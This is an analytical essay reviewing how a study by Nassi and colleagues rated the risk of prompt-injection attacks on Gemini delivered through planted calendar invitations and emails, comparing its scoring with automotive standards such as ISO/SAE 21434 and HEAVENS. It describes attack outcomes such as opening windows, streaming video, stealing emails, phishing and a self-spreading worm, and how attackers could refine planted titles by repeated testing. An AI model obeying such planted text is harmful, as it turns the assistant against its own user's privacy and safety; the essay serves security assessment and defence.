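Privacy affects the impact levels more than any other category. Six threats are rated severe or critical: phishing, opened windows, video streaming, the theft of meeting details, the theft of emails and the worm. Privacy is the highest-rated category for all six. Without the privacy ratings, opened windows would drop to severe, phishing to moderate, video streaming to minor and the other three to negligible.

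This result is reasonable for a product whose main asset is personal data, but it means that the upper half of the study's ranking depends on a few decisions about what counts as sensitive. Safety ratings, which tend to dominate in assessments of cars, determine the order only among lower-ranked threats, such as toxic content and the unwanted activation of a boiler.

### Two ratings that don't match

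The study rates the safety impact of disinformation inconsistently. In the text, Nassi and colleagues rate it as minor because false information could affect the user's mood and mental well-being. Their summary table lists both the safety impact and the overall score as negligible. If the text is correct, the overall score should be minor under the highest-rating rule.

The text is probably correct. The researchers rate spam as minor for almost the same reason, and it would be odd if disinformation, which lasts longer, did less harm.

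The other inconsistency is within the table. The file download has a moderate safety impact, a minor operational impact and negligible ratings elsewhere, but its overall score is minor. The other 13 overall scores all equal the highest rating in their row, so this looks like a slip.

It is harder to tell which entry is wrong, because the text describes how the download worked but gives no reasons for its impact ratings. A moderate safety impact means a significant mental effect, and an unexpected file on a phone would hardly cause one. The next threat in the table, locating the user, also has a moderate safety impact, which makes sense because someone may be stalking the user. The researchers may have copied that rating into the wrong row. In that case, the score of minor is correct and the safety rating should be lower. But if the file were malware, its impact could be well above moderate,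 and most of the harm would fall under privacy or money instead of safety.

| Threat | Published score | Highest-rating rule |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | Negligible | Minor, using the safety rating in the text |
| File download | Minor | Moderate, using the safety rating in the table |

Either correction would raise the threat's final risk by one level. Neither affects the six most harmful threats, and automotive assessments contain similar slips. *Vehicular Platoon Communication*, for example, describes the impact of replayed messages as medium and then, a few sentences later, as major. Still, the mistake in the download's score shows why filling in such a table by hand requires care. The web tool calculates the score from the four ratings, so it would have returned moderate.

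### Why not add the harms together?

The highest-rating rule does not add up harm across categories. Opening the windows puts the user's safety and privacy at risk, while streaming video from the phone mainly affects privacy, but both score critical. An attack that did severe damage in all four categories would score no higher than one that did so in only one.

Adding the ratings would take every harm into account, but it produces strange results. If the levels count as 0 to 4, opening the windows scores 8 and stealing emails scores 4. Switching on the boiler also scores 4, from a moderate safety rating and minor financial and operational ones, though few people would consider it as bad as a stranger reading their email. Averaging is no better, because the three categories that the email theft doesn't affect would lower its score to 1, which is minor.

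The numbers also show only the order of seriousness. Adding them assumes that the step from minor to moderate is as large as the step from severe to critical, which the scale does not establish.

HEAVENS 2.0 uses a more careful kind of sum. Its four levels count as 0, 1, 10 and 100, so one very serious harm outweighs several small ones. Safety and financial harm have a weight of 10, and operational and privacy harm a weight of 1. The overall impact is

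$$I = \frac{\sum w_i I_i}{100 \sum w_i}$$

where $I_i$ is the value for a category and $w_i$ is its weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps the result between 0 and 1, however many categories an analyst adds.

Abouelnaga and Jakobs apply the formula to an attack that slows traffic with false speed limits. They score safety at 1, financial harm at 10, operational harm at 100 and privacy at 0. The result is 210 divided by 2,200, or about 0.095, which rates as a major impact. The highest-rating rule would have rated the impact severe because of the operational harm.

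The weights reflect a view about what matters in a car. *ACTISM* (2024), which takes its impact thresholds from HEAVENS 2.0, argues that safety deserves priority because safety failures have the most serious consequences for vehicle occupants and other road users. But the same weights would suit an assistant poorly. Suppose an attacker abuses one person's private data and the case reaches the media, with no other harm. Privacy then scores 10, and the overall impact is 10 divided by 2,200, or about 0.005, which is rated negligible. Even the worst privacy violation on the scale, with many victims and extensive media coverage, scores about 0.045 and is rated only moderate. A carmaker may be able to accept these ratings because privacy is rarely the main concern when an attack could affect the brakes. In an assessment of Gemini, the weights would understate most of the serious threats.

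The highest-rating rule avoids this dilution, and an analyst doesn't have to decide how much leaked data is as bad as a physical injury. But the threshold table still compares different kinds of harm, because each row implies that its four descriptions are equally bad. The thresholds therefore act, in effect, as weights. A loss of more than $10,000 is on the same level as a threat to life, and so is the exposure of sensitive data. Someone who thinks a threat to life is far worse than the other two will disagree with the scores even if they accept every individual rating.

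An analyst can also keep the impact categories separate. EVITA, an earlier automotive research project, gave each attack a separate risk level for every kind of harm and had no formula for merging them. This preserves the difference between a burglary and a video leak, but a manager with 14 threats has to read 56 risk levels. Nassi and colleagues publish all four impact ratings next to each score, so readers can compare the individual ratings when two threats have the same score. *TARA Framework* also lets users replace the maximum with another calculation or redefine the levels.

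### What a thousand dollars means

The financial ratings are easy to check because they are based on fixed sums of money. An analyst can look up what a boiler costs to run for two days or what a bank allows without a PIN, and two analysts who start from the same figures should reach the same level. Nassi and colleagues rate the boiler as a minor financial harm because a user who is away might not notice it running for hours or days.

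The weakness of fixed amounts is that a $900 loss may be a month's rent for one user and barely noticeable for another. EVITA also used fixed amounts, of about €10, €100 and €1,000. HEAVENS replaced them with descriptions of how the loss affects the victim, which can be tolerable, substantial or a threat to the organisation's existence. Abouelnaga and Jakobs consider this more practical because €100,000 can be trivial for one organisation and ruinous for another.

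The HEAVENS approach is harder to apply to an assistant with a very large number of users, because an analyst would have to decide whose finances to consider. Choosing "a typical user" would bring back much of the vagueness that fixed sums remove. A company that assesses an assistant for its own staff could use relative levels more easily because it knows its own finances.

In the Gemini study, this choice doesn't affect the scores, and all 14 would be the same without the financial column. The highest financial rating is moderate, for phishing, which is already rated critical for privacy. The thresholds would matter for an assistant that can make payments, where financial loss could easily be the largest harm.

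### One victim or thousands

The impact score does not depend on the number of victims, so the worm scores no higher than the theft of one user's emails. Counting victims would not change this, because the single theft is already rated critical, the highest level.

In *A quantitative methodology for systemic impact assessment of cyber threats*, Jayaratne, Lu and colleagues (2025) object to a similar gap in the standard automotive TARA, which stops at the boundary of the vehicle even though a car disabled by an attacker on a motorway affects everyone behind it. They simulated cases such as sudden braking that leads to a chain of collisions, and counted the outcomes in each severity class, whereas a conventional rating would give a single level based on the worst injury. For the braking attack, they found two outcomes in the highest class, four in the next and one in the lowest class that involves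 injuries.

The Gemini study has some reasons for leaving scale out. It assesses the risk to an individual user, who loses the same emails whether or not the attack spreads to anyone else. Almost all of its attacks are also easy to repeat, so if the impact rating counted potential victims, most of the ratings might rise together and the ranking would hardly change. The number of victims would also be hard to estimate credibly. Jayaratne and colleagues could simulate traffic, but a forecast for the worm would depend on how many of a victim's contacts use the assistant and how often they ask it about their email. The Gemini study never ran the worm, so it has no measured rate of spread to start from.

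These reasons are less convincing for the worm than for the other attacks on the list. Those attacks reach more people only if the attacker keeps choosing targets, while a worm spreads without further effort and may reach people the attacker has never heard of. Google and its regulators also have to consider the total harm to all users, and by that measure a worm is clearly worse than a single theft.

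EVITA's scale accounts for how many vehicles or drivers an attack affects. It has five levels, like the Gemini study's, but reserves the highest, level 4, for harm to several vehicles. Fatal injuries are level 3 in one vehicle and level 4 in several, and tracking is level 3 for one driver and level 4 for many. On a scale like this, the theft of one user's emails would drop to severe and the worm would remain critical. However, an attack that could kill one person would no longer get the highest rating, which many analysts would find hard to accept. They could avoid this by keeping the Gemini study's levels and recording next to each score whether the attack can spread by itself.

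## Rating practicality: how attacker effort becomes a score

The other half of a risk rating is the effort an attack requires. The automotive standard and the Gemini study both split this effort into factors, score each factor and combine the scores into a label. The two methods can give very different labels to attacks that are difficult in several ways at once, even though their scales look alike.

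### Points for effort

The most detailed approach in ISO/SAE 21434 measures "attack potential". It comes from ISO/IEC 18045, an older standard for evaluating the security of IT products, and it has five factors. Elapsed time covers finding the weakness as well as developing and using the attack. Expertise means general skill, while knowledge means information about this particular target and how closely its maker guards it. The window of opportunity describes how easily, and for how long, the attacker can get at the target. Equipment ranges from ordinary tools to several kinds of custom-built ones. More effort earns more points:

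| Factor | Points for each level |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

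The analyst adds up the five numbers. A sum of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. Breier and Hou give these points and bands, and so does *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023), which applies attack trees to the risk standards for cars and railways. The numbers are only examples.

The factors have very different weights. Elapsed time can add up to 19 points, while expertise can add only 8. The biggest step in the table, from one month to six months, adds 13 points, which is also the highest total an attack can have and still be rated high feasibility. Elapsed time is the only factor that can move an attack out of the high band by itself. An attack that requires strictly confidential knowledge but is otherwise trivial scores 11, so its feasibility is still high.

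Breier and Hou show how much an attack's practicality rating depends on which attacker the analyst assumes. They rate four cases in which an attacker uses an electromagnetic pulse to make the same chip skip its check on a software update. The first person to do this needs up to six months, an expert's skill and specialised equipment, which scores 27 points, or very low practicality. Someone who follows the published procedure on their own car needs about a week and scores 11, or high. Someone who follows it in a repair workshop has less time with the car and scores 15, or medium. Someone who follows it but must secretly remove the part from a stranger's car and put it back scores 21, or low.

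Smart card certifiers avoid part of this problem by rating the effort to discover an attack separately from the effort to repeat it. ISO/SAE 21434 does not make this distinction. Breier and Hou propose rating the effort to repeat an attack by default, because cars stay in service for well over a decade and attack procedures spread in that time.

Greiner and colleagues, cited by Breier and Hou, found that analysts understand the window of opportunity in very different ways and that attack-potential ratings often don't reflect reality. HEAVENS 2.0 therefore splits this factor into how close the attacker has to get and how often the target is exposed, and uses a table to combine the two.

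### Two shortcuts and a rival scale

The standard's other two approaches require less judgement. One uses four CVSS metrics: how the attacker reaches the system, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires, and whether a user has to do something. The other uses only the first of these, rating network attacks high, adjacent-network attacks medium, local attacks low, and physical attacks very low.

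The simplest approach would be little use for an assistant. Every attack in the Gemini study arrives over the internet, so all would rate high, even phishing, which fails unless the user types in a password or card number. *In-depth exploration on ISO/SAE 21434 and its correlations with existing standards* (Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci) cites an earlier finding that the three approaches are not equivalent or interchangeable, so the choice of approach can mislead people who act on the ratings.

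Many companies use HEAVENS instead. Its first version had four factors, each scored from 0 for an easy attack to 3 for a hard one. It left out elapsed time on the grounds that the other four factors already reflect it. Practitioners found it confusing that the most serious threats had the lowest scores, so Lautenbach and colleagues reversed the scale in HEAVENS 2.0. A layman now scores 3 and a team of experts 0. If all factors have equal weight, the feasibility is

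$$F = \frac{\sum a_i}{3n}$$

where $a_i$ is the score for each factor and $n$ is the number of factors. The result lies between 0 and 1. Values of 0.8 or more are high, values from 0.6 up to 0.8 are medium, values from 0.3 up to 0.6 are low, and anything less is very low. Because the formula divides by the number of factors, an analyst can add a factor without redrawing the bands.

Nassi and colleagues use almost the same scale as HEAVENS. Their factors also run from 0 to 3, with 3 the easiest for the attacker, and have equal weight. Their four levels of knowledge (public, restricted, sensitive and critical) have the same names as in HEAVENS. They adapted the ISO standard and do not cite HEAVENS, so it matters whether a HEAVENS-style scale produces the same ratings as the standard's points.

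In 2025, Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting argued in *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination* that HEAVENS ratings very nearly match the standard's. They assess companies against the standard and had noticed that many of them used HEAVENS. They compared the original HEAVENS scale with the standard's points for all 256 combinations of the four factors the methods share. HEAVENS does not rate elapsed time, so they calculated it as half the sum of the standard's points for the other factors. They also merged the top two of HEAVENS's five levels to match the standard's four. They reported that the two methods agreed in 189 combinations, while HEAVENS gave a lower rating in 12 and a higher one in 55, never differing by more than one level.

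The printed rules do not produce this result, however. Suppose a layman could carry out an attack with standard equipment, but only with strictly confidential knowledge and a difficult window of opportunity. The standard's points for these factors add up to 21, and the calculated time adds 10.5, for a total of 31.5 and a rating of very low. The HEAVENS scores add up to 6, which gives a rating of medium, two levels away. Across all 256 combinations, the standard's points give very low in 150 cases, while the printed HEAVENS table gives it in 35 at most. The two methods can therefore agree in no more than 141 combinations, so the published count must come from different settings.

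Even a correct count would not settle the question, because Röttgermann and colleagues calculate the elapsed time from the other factors. Their comparison therefore excludes attacks that are slow but easy in every other way, and the standard's steep time scale matters most for these attacks. They rightly point out that different experts will score the same factor differently anyway, and that the standard's own three approaches disagree with one another. HEAVENS is a reasonable method, but its ratings can't simply replace ratings based on the standard's points.

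### Six factors for an assistant

Nassi and colleagues keep the standard's five factors, redefine their levels and add a sixth for user interaction.

| Factor | 3 (easiest) | 2 | 1 | 0 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Laptop or smartphone | One graphics processor, server or software-defined radio | Cluster of graphics processors | Tools that only threat actors own, such as Pegasus spyware |
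| Expertise | Minor understanding of computers | Bachelor's-level computing skills | PhD-level AI skills | Group of data scientists |
| Window of opportunity | Any time | Frequent, such as certain hours of the day | About once a month | About once a year |
| Knowledge | Nothing, or only what is on the internet | User's email address | User's password | How the assistant is implemented |
| Elapsed time | Under a day | Under a week | Under a month | Under a year |
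| User interaction | None | Frequent action, such as asking about meetings | Unusual action, such as asking about recent Google Docs | Extensive, such as entering personal details |

An attack's practicality score is the mean of the six scores. The attack is rated very unlikely if the mean is below 0.6, unlikely if it is below 1.2, moderately likely below 1.8, likely below 2.4, and very likely from 2.4 to 3.

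Some labels mean different things in HEAVENS and in the Gemini study. Ansys' *Risk Graph*, which quotes the original HEAVENS definitions, describes "restricted" knowledge as design information that companies share under a non-disclosure agreement. The Gemini study applies the label to an email address. HEAVENS lists software source code as sensitive knowledge, the second-hardest level, while the Gemini study puts the assistant's implementation at the hardest. HEAVENS classes hundreds of linked computers as specialised equipment because an attacker could get them without much trouble. The Gemini study rates a cluster of graphics processors one level harder, although an attacker could rent one.

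The knowledge factor combines information about the victim with information about the system. Knowing an email address helps an attacker reach one person, whereas knowing how the assistant is implemented would help against every user. The factor's levels also overlap, because many email addresses are on the internet and could therefore count as public.

User interaction is a sensible addition, because an attack that relies on a common request is easier than one that relies on a rare request. CVSS has a similar metric with fewer levels. HEAVENS 2.0 would cover part of this under the window of opportunity, since it distinguishes exposure that the attacker can trigger from exposure that merely happens often. Nassi and colleagues rate the window as unlimited because the attacker can send the invitation at any time, and they count the wait for the user's question separately.

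For nearly all of the 14 threats, the scores are the same. The attacker uses a laptop (3), has a bachelor's-level skill in computing (2), can strike at any time (3), knows the victim's email address (2), prepares in less than a day (3) and relies on an ordinary request (2):

$$\frac{3+2+3+2+3+2}{6} = \frac{15}{6} = 2.5$$

This is very likely. Phishing is the exception because the user has to supply the information that the attacker wants, so user interaction scores 0:

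$$\frac{3+2+3+2+3+0}{6} = \frac{13}{6} \approx 2.17$$

Phishing is therefore likely. If the analyst treated the email address as public, the results would be 2.67 and 2.33, and neither label would change.

A one-point drop in any of the six scores would change the usual label to "likely". The scores must add up to at least 15 to reach the top band, and they add up to exactly 15, so losing a point would lower the mean to 2.33. This would happen if, for example, the attacker needed three days of preparation instead of one.

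The study rates toxic content, spam and disinformation delivered through a shared Google document as very likely. However, it also gives asking about recent Google Docs as an example of an unusual user action, which scores 1. By that definition, these attacks should be rated likely. The score of 2 fits calendar invitations instead.

The preparation time also depends on whether the attacker has to find a working prompt or can copy a published one. Nassi and colleagues published their invitation titles word for word, so someone who copied them would have needed minutes. They do not say how long they spent finding wording that worked. The copier's advantage probably doesn't last as long with an assistant as with a car, because Google can change the assistant for everyone at once and make a published prompt useless. A score of 3 for elapsed time was fair for an attacker in early 2025 who already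 had the prompts, but discovering a new one after a change could take longer.

### What averaging hides

Suppose an attack resembles the usual case in every way, except that the attacker must also know how Google implemented the assistant. This is a far more serious obstacle than an email address. Few people outside Google have such knowledge, and most attackers would have no way of getting it. The knowledge score drops from 2 to 0, and the mean becomes

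$$\frac{3+2+3+0+3+2}{6} = \frac{13}{6} \approx 2.17$$

The attack is still likely, with exactly the same score as phishing.

If an attack requires the secret implementation but is as easy as possible in the other five respects, it scores 15/6, or 2.5, which rates as very likely. An attack that requires spyware on the level of Pegasus but nothing else gets the same score. Because the score is an average, five easy factors can make up for one that rules out almost every attacker. The study's highest-rating rule keeps a critical harm from being averaged away, but the practicality score has no similar rule for obstacles.

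These examples are unrealistic for many attacks, because someone who needs secret information must also spend time getting it and probably needs more skill, so the other scores should drop too. But a former employee may already have the information, in which case the other scores should stay where they are. The practicality score would then be right for a few insiders and far too high for everyone else.

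The standard's points fit some of these cases better than others. The table below uses the Gemini study's labels, so an email address counts as restricted knowledge and the assistant's implementation counts as strictly confidential ("critical" in HEAVENS).

| Attack | Practicality score | Standard's points | HEAVENS 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual case | 2.5, very likely | 6, high | 0.83, high |
| Phishing | 2.17, likely | 6, high | 0.83, high |
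| Usual case plus secret implementation | 2.17, likely | 14, medium | 0.67, medium |
| The same, plus an expert and six months | 1.5, moderately likely | 34, very low | 0.58, low |

The single obstacle lowers the rating by one level in all three methods. The standard has little advantage here because it also adds up its factors, and the total of 14 barely reaches the medium band. If the analyst rated the implementation as confidential instead of strictly confidential, the total would be 10 and the rating would stay high.

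The methods diverge when an attack faces several obstacles. An attack that requires secret information, an expert and six months of work gets the lowest of the standard's four ratings but the middle of the Gemini study's five. Most of this difference comes from time. Six months adds 17 points in the standard, more than two-thirds of what an attack needs to rate very low. In the Gemini study, it can lower the mean by only half a point, because each factor makes up a sixth of the total.

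The study's scale is better for phishing because the standard's points and HEAVENS 2.0 don't account for the need to persuade a victim to type in a card number. Both therefore give phishing the same rating as the usual case.

Taking the lowest score instead of the mean would solve the problem of the secret implementation, but it would underrate phishing. Both attacks have a 0 among their scores and would be rated very unlikely, although people do enter their passwords on fake websites. The first attack can't start without the secret information, whereas phishing's need for extensive user interaction only means that many targets won't go along with it. A better rule would let the analyst mark some obstacles as essential and cap the score if most of the assumed attackers can't overcome them. The analyst would then have to specify those attackers more exactly.

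Averaging effort levels also has the same weakness as adding up harms, because the levels show only an order. Breier and Hou describe a study Breier wrote with Schröder on attacks against the machine-learning models in self-driving cars. The study used separate indicators for the attacker's effort and concluded that no single value could express it.

Breier and Hou also compare some attacks without arithmetic. One attack path dominates another if it is no harder on any of the five factors and does at least as much damage. The harder path can't raise the risk until someone closes the easier one. This also applies well to an assistant. An attack that needs both an email address and the secret implementation is irrelevant while the same attack works with the address alone, but it becomes relevant once a defence stops the simpler version. Unlike the mean, this comparison needs only the order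 of the levels, but it can't rank two attacks when each is easier in a different respect.

### Whether the injection works

No factor in either scale measures how often an attack succeeds once the attacker has done everything right. This matters more for an assistant than for most software. A language model usually generates each word with some randomness, so the same planted title might open the shutters on one attempt and do nothing on the next.

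The Gemini study reports no success rates, only videos showing that each demonstrated attack worked at least once. An attack that works nine times out of ten and one that works once in a hundred would both score 2.5 if they required the same effort.

A low success rate doesn't necessarily protect the user, because attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

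$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Success per attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 39% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 99% |
| 50% | 97% | 99.9% | Almost certain |

Each time the assistant reads the planted text counts as one attempt. If the invitation is for a recurring meeting, a user who asks about the calendar every working day gives the attacker 10 attempts in two weeks. The formula also applies to a group of people. An attacker who sends an invitation to 50 employees and needs to succeed against only one has a 39% chance of success, even if the attack works once in a hundred tries.

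The independence assumption often overstates the attacker's chance of success. Suppose a filter always blocks the planted text on half of all accounts, and each attempt on the other half has a 20% chance of success. The average is 10%, as in the middle row of the table. But after 10 attempts on one randomly chosen account, the chance of at least one success is 45% instead of 65%, and more attempts can't raise it above 50%. Repeated failures may also expose the attack, because a user can notice an invitation with a strange title and delete it.

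Under the evaluation manual from Common Criteria (2022), an international scheme for certifying IT products, testers should consider whether they can extrapolate from a first test to show that an attack would probably succeed after a given number of attempts. Breier and Hou account for unreliable hardware attacks through elapsed time, since an attack that often fails takes longer to complete.

The same could be done for an assistant. With a 10% success rate, an attacker needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. At one attempt a day, this takes just over three weeks, so elapsed time would score 1 instead of 3. The practicality score would fall from 2.5 to 2.17, and the attack would be rated likely instead of very likely. With the standard's points, the total would rise from 6 to 10, and the rating would stay high.

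This adjustment works only when the attacker has a single target and can wait. An attacker who doesn't care which of 22 people falls for the attack can send all the invitations on the same afternoon. Reporting the measured success rate next to the practicality score, along with the number of attempts and the version of the assistant, would be clearer. Readers could then work out the risk for one attempt or a hundred, and see when a fix had made an attack less reliable but no more laborious.

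### When the attacker has an AI model

The expertise and time factors describe what a person can do, and in 2026 that person can use an AI model. HEAVENS defines a layman as someone who can follow the simple instructions that come with an attack tool but can't make progress "if the instructions or the tools do not work as expected" (as quoted by Ansys). A capable model would help most at this point because, if its safeguards don't stop it, it can suggest why a planted title failed and write another version. The layman then has some of the ability to improvise that HEAVENS reserves for proficient attackers.

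An attacker can also practise on a copy of the target. Breier and Hou rate the window of opportunity as unlimited for anyone who buys a spare part of the same type, because the buyer can experiment on it in a laboratory for as long as necessary. Someone attacking an assistant can similarly practise on their own account. An AI model could send that account one invitation after another, check which ones work and keep the most reliable. This would reduce the attacker's working time and raise the success rate before the victim received anything.

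How much AI help has already lowered attackers' effort is uncertain. Nassi and colleagues didn't compare attackers with and without it, and Breier and Hou, writing in October 2026, have no rule for it. The nearest thing to evidence is their chip example, in which a published procedure cut the time for an attack from months to about a week. That removed 16 points and moved the attack from the lowest rating to the highest. A model that could work out such a procedure for its user would have a similar effect on the score, even if the procedure had never been published.

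The time score for the usual Gemini attack is already at its maximum. If AI help allowed a layman to do the work of a graduate, the mean would rise only from 2.5 to 2.67, and the label would remain "very likely". The standard's total would halve from 6 to 3, but its rating would remain "high". These attacks were so easy in 2025 that neither scale has much room to show them becoming easier.

The effect would be greater for the difficult attack from the earlier comparison, which requires an expert, six months and the assistant's secret implementation. If a layman with an AI model could complete it in a week, still with the secret information, the practicality score would rise from 1.5 (moderately likely) to 2.17 (likely). The standard's total would fall from 34 to 12, raising its rating from very low to high. If the model only enabled a graduate to complete the attack in a month, the results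 would be 1.83 (likely) and 18 (medium).

The standard's steep time scale therefore gives proper weight to an attack that takes half a year, but it also makes the rating depend heavily on an estimate that a better model could overturn. Breier and Hou recommend reopening a decision about a chip whenever someone publishes an attack on the same family of components. For assistants, it would make sense to recheck the expertise and time scores whenever attackers gain access to a markedly more capable model, starting with the attacks whose low ratings depend on those scores.

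## Combining the ratings: the risk matrix and the 73% result

Each threat now has two labels, one for the harm it would do and one for how easily someone could carry it out. The risk matrix turns each pair of labels into a single risk level. In the Gemini study, this step gives the result reported in the abstract, that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk to users.

### Reading the matrix

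The matrix has a row for each of the five practicality levels and a column for each of the five impact levels. Each cell contains one of six risk levels, from very low to critical. An analyst reads a threat's risk level from the cell where its row and column meet. Opening the windows is very likely and has a critical impact, so its risk is critical. Phishing also has a critical impact but is only likely, so its risk is one level lower, at very high.

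The table below gives the exact risk level for the 11 cells that the study's ratings fall in, before or after defences. For the other cells, it shows only whether the risk reaches "high", the threshold used for the 73% result.

| Practicality | Negligible impact | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Low | Medium | High | Very high | Critical |
| Likely | Below high | Below high | High or above | High or above | Very high |
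| Moderately likely | Below high | Below high | Below high | High or above | High or above |
| Unlikely | Very low | Very low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Very unlikely | Below high | Below high | Below high | Below high | Below high |

An unlikely attack can't rate above medium risk, however much harm it would do. A very easy attack with negligible impact still counts as low risk.

Someone chose the risk label for each of the matrix's 25 cells, and *TARA Framework* lets users change any of them. Nassi and colleagues describe combining the ratings as multiplication, and *TARA Framework* gives the formula as "Impact × Likelihood", but the matrix doesn't follow that formula. A negligible impact counts as 0, so multiplication would always give a risk of 0, whereas the matrix gives a low risk if the attack is very likely and a very low risk if it is unlikely.

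Some assessments of AI systems multiply a likelihood score by an impact score, as *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) does in a case study of a healthcare system. A likelihood of 1 and an impact of 4 then always produce the same result as a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 1, even though the analyst may think that a rare disaster is worse than a constant nuisance. With a table, the analyst can rate each combination separately, although someone else may reasonably rate it differently.

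### The 14 risk levels

| Risk | Threats |
|---|---|
| Critical (4) | Streaming video, opening windows, stealing emails, spreading a worm |
| Very high (2) | Stealing meeting details, phishing |
| High (4) | Toxic content, turning on the boiler, switching lights, locating the user |
| Medium (3) | Spam, deleting or adding calendar events, downloading a file |
| Low (1) | Disinformation |

All of these threats except phishing have a practicality score of 2.5, which puts them in the "very likely" row. Each impact level in that row has a different risk level, from low for negligible impact and medium for minor impact up to critical. The risk levels of 13 of the 14 threats therefore differ only because their impact ratings differ. Practicality affects the ranking only by moving phishing down from critical to very high.

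Threats to a car usually vary more in feasibility, so the matrix has more effect on their risk values. For the chip attack that Breier and Hou rated in four ways, the standard's example matrix gives risk values from 1 to 4 if the impact is major.

The uniform practicality scores in the Gemini study are reasonable, because in nearly all the attacks the attacker sends planted text and waits for the user to make an ordinary request. The study therefore has one finding about effort, which applies to almost every attack, and a separate ranking of outcomes by harm. The matrix adds little to these two results. It mainly provides the label "high", which lets readers count the threats above a given level of risk.

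### Where the 73% comes from

Ten of the 14 threats are high or above, which is 71%. The published figure of 73% matches 11 out of 15.

The extra threat is probably a second count of video streaming. The researchers demonstrated this attack through a calendar invitation and an email, and the study's summary table gives it two rows but only one risk level. If each row counts as a critical threat, the total rises to 15 and the number at high or above rises to 11. Nassi and colleagues mention 15 exploits and give the same 73% in their abstracts for two conferences, DEF CON in August 2025 and CODE BLUE.

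This explanation is an inference, since the study doesn't show the calculation. Counting only the 11 threats that the researchers demonstrated themselves also gives 73%, because 8 of them are high or above. But 11 out of 15 seems more likely, because the study describes its 73% as a share of the threats it analysed, and the talks include phishing and the worm among the attacks.

The difference between 71% and 73% hardly matters, but other ways of dividing the list change the percentage more. Combining the boiler and the lights into one threat gives 9 out of 13, or 69%. Combining the file download with the location gives 10 out of 13, or 77%. If the list contained only the five classes of attack, each with the risk level of its worst threat, the result would be 3 out of 5, or 60%.

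A larger problem is that readers can mistake the percentage for an estimate about a wider population of attacks. The researchers chose these threats to show what planted text could do. They did not sample at random from all possible attacks on Gemini, and no complete list of those attacks exists. The percentage would rise if they added an attack that unlocks the front door and fall if they added several harmless pranks, even though the assistant would be exactly as safe as before. The 73% therefore describes only the researchers' list, and doesn't mean that 73% of attacks on assistants are dangerous or that a user has a 73% chance of suffering one.

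### Changing the ratings

The 73% result could also change if another analyst rated some threats differently, but it would stay the same if each of the 13 very likely threats lost one practicality point. An analyst might deduct that point if, for example, the attack relied on an unusual request instead of a common one. Each threat's score would fall from 2.5 to 14/6, or about 2.33, making it likely instead of very likely. The four critical risks would drop to very high, but ten threats would still be high or above, because even a moderate impact reaches "high" in the "likely" row.

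A harsher test is to accept the beliefs that, according to Nassi and colleagues, led companies to underestimate these attacks. Suppose an attacker really does need PhD-level AI skills, a cluster of graphics processors and inside knowledge of the assistant. With the other three factors unchanged, the mean falls to

$$\frac{1+1+3+0+3+2}{6} = \frac{10}{6} \approx 1.67$$

This is moderately likely. Phishing drops to 8/6, or about 1.33, which is in the same band. Six threats are still rated high or above: video streaming, opened windows, theft of emails, theft of meeting details, phishing and the worm. If the attacker also needs several weeks to prepare, phishing falls to medium, but the other five ratings don't change.

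So by the study's own method, several of these attacks would have deserved attention even if the companies had been right about the effort involved. This seems a better reply to the companies than the 73% result. However, the ratings hold up partly because the method averages the factors, which lets easy ones offset serious obstacles. Under the automotive standard's points system, an attack that needs an expert, specialised equipment and strictly confidential knowledge scores 21, which means low feasibility.

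The results are more sensitive to changes in impact. If every impact rating dropped by one level, only six threats would be high or above. If only the boiler and lights ratings dropped to minor, the number would be eight. The study gives no reason for rating the safety impact of these two as moderate, and a light that comes on unexpectedly would frighten some people but only puzzle others.

| Change | Threats at high or above |
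|---|---|
| None | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| One practicality point less for the 13 very likely threats | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| All threats only moderately likely | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| All impacts one level lower | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| Minor impact for the boiler and the lights | 8 of 14 (57%) |
| File download corrected to moderate impact | 11 of 14 (79%) |
| All impacts one level higher, up to critical | 13 of 14 (93%) |

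The result also depends on the labels in the matrix. Four threats are in the cell for very likely attacks with a moderate impact. If the researchers had labelled that cell "medium" instead of "high", the result would have been 6 out of 14, or 43%, with the same individual ratings.

The claim that most of the threats are high risk therefore depends on a few borderline decisions. It is much better supported that a planted invitation or email can cause serious harm, because six threats stay at high or above in every row of the table. A reader could reject the 73% figure and still think those six threats justify a fix.

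### The case against risk matrices

Risk analysts have long criticised matrices. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) lists 24 problems and describes Anthony Cox as the best-known critic, whose work prompted much of the later debate. In 2008, Cox showed that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, partly because the bands are so coarse that very different risks can receive the same label. A matrix can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

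Such a reversal is easy to construct with the Gemini study's matrix. Suppose the five practicality levels were equal bands of probability, so that "unlikely" meant 20% to 40% and "very likely" meant at least 80%. Now suppose one attack has a 25% chance of taking a user's $200,000 house deposit, and another has a 90% chance of taking $9,000.

| | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | $200,000 (critical) | $9,000 (severe) |
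| Probability | 25% (unlikely) | 90% (very likely) |
| Expected loss | $50,000 | $8,100 |
| Risk in the matrix | Medium | Very high |

The first attack has about six times the expected loss, but its risk rating is two levels lower. This is partly because the top impact level has no upper limit, so a loss of $200,000 counts the same as one of $11,000.

*A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* advises against relying mainly on qualitative rankings because they can hide important differences when one risk is orders of magnitude larger than the others. The worm may be an example, since it rates no higher than the theft of one user's emails.

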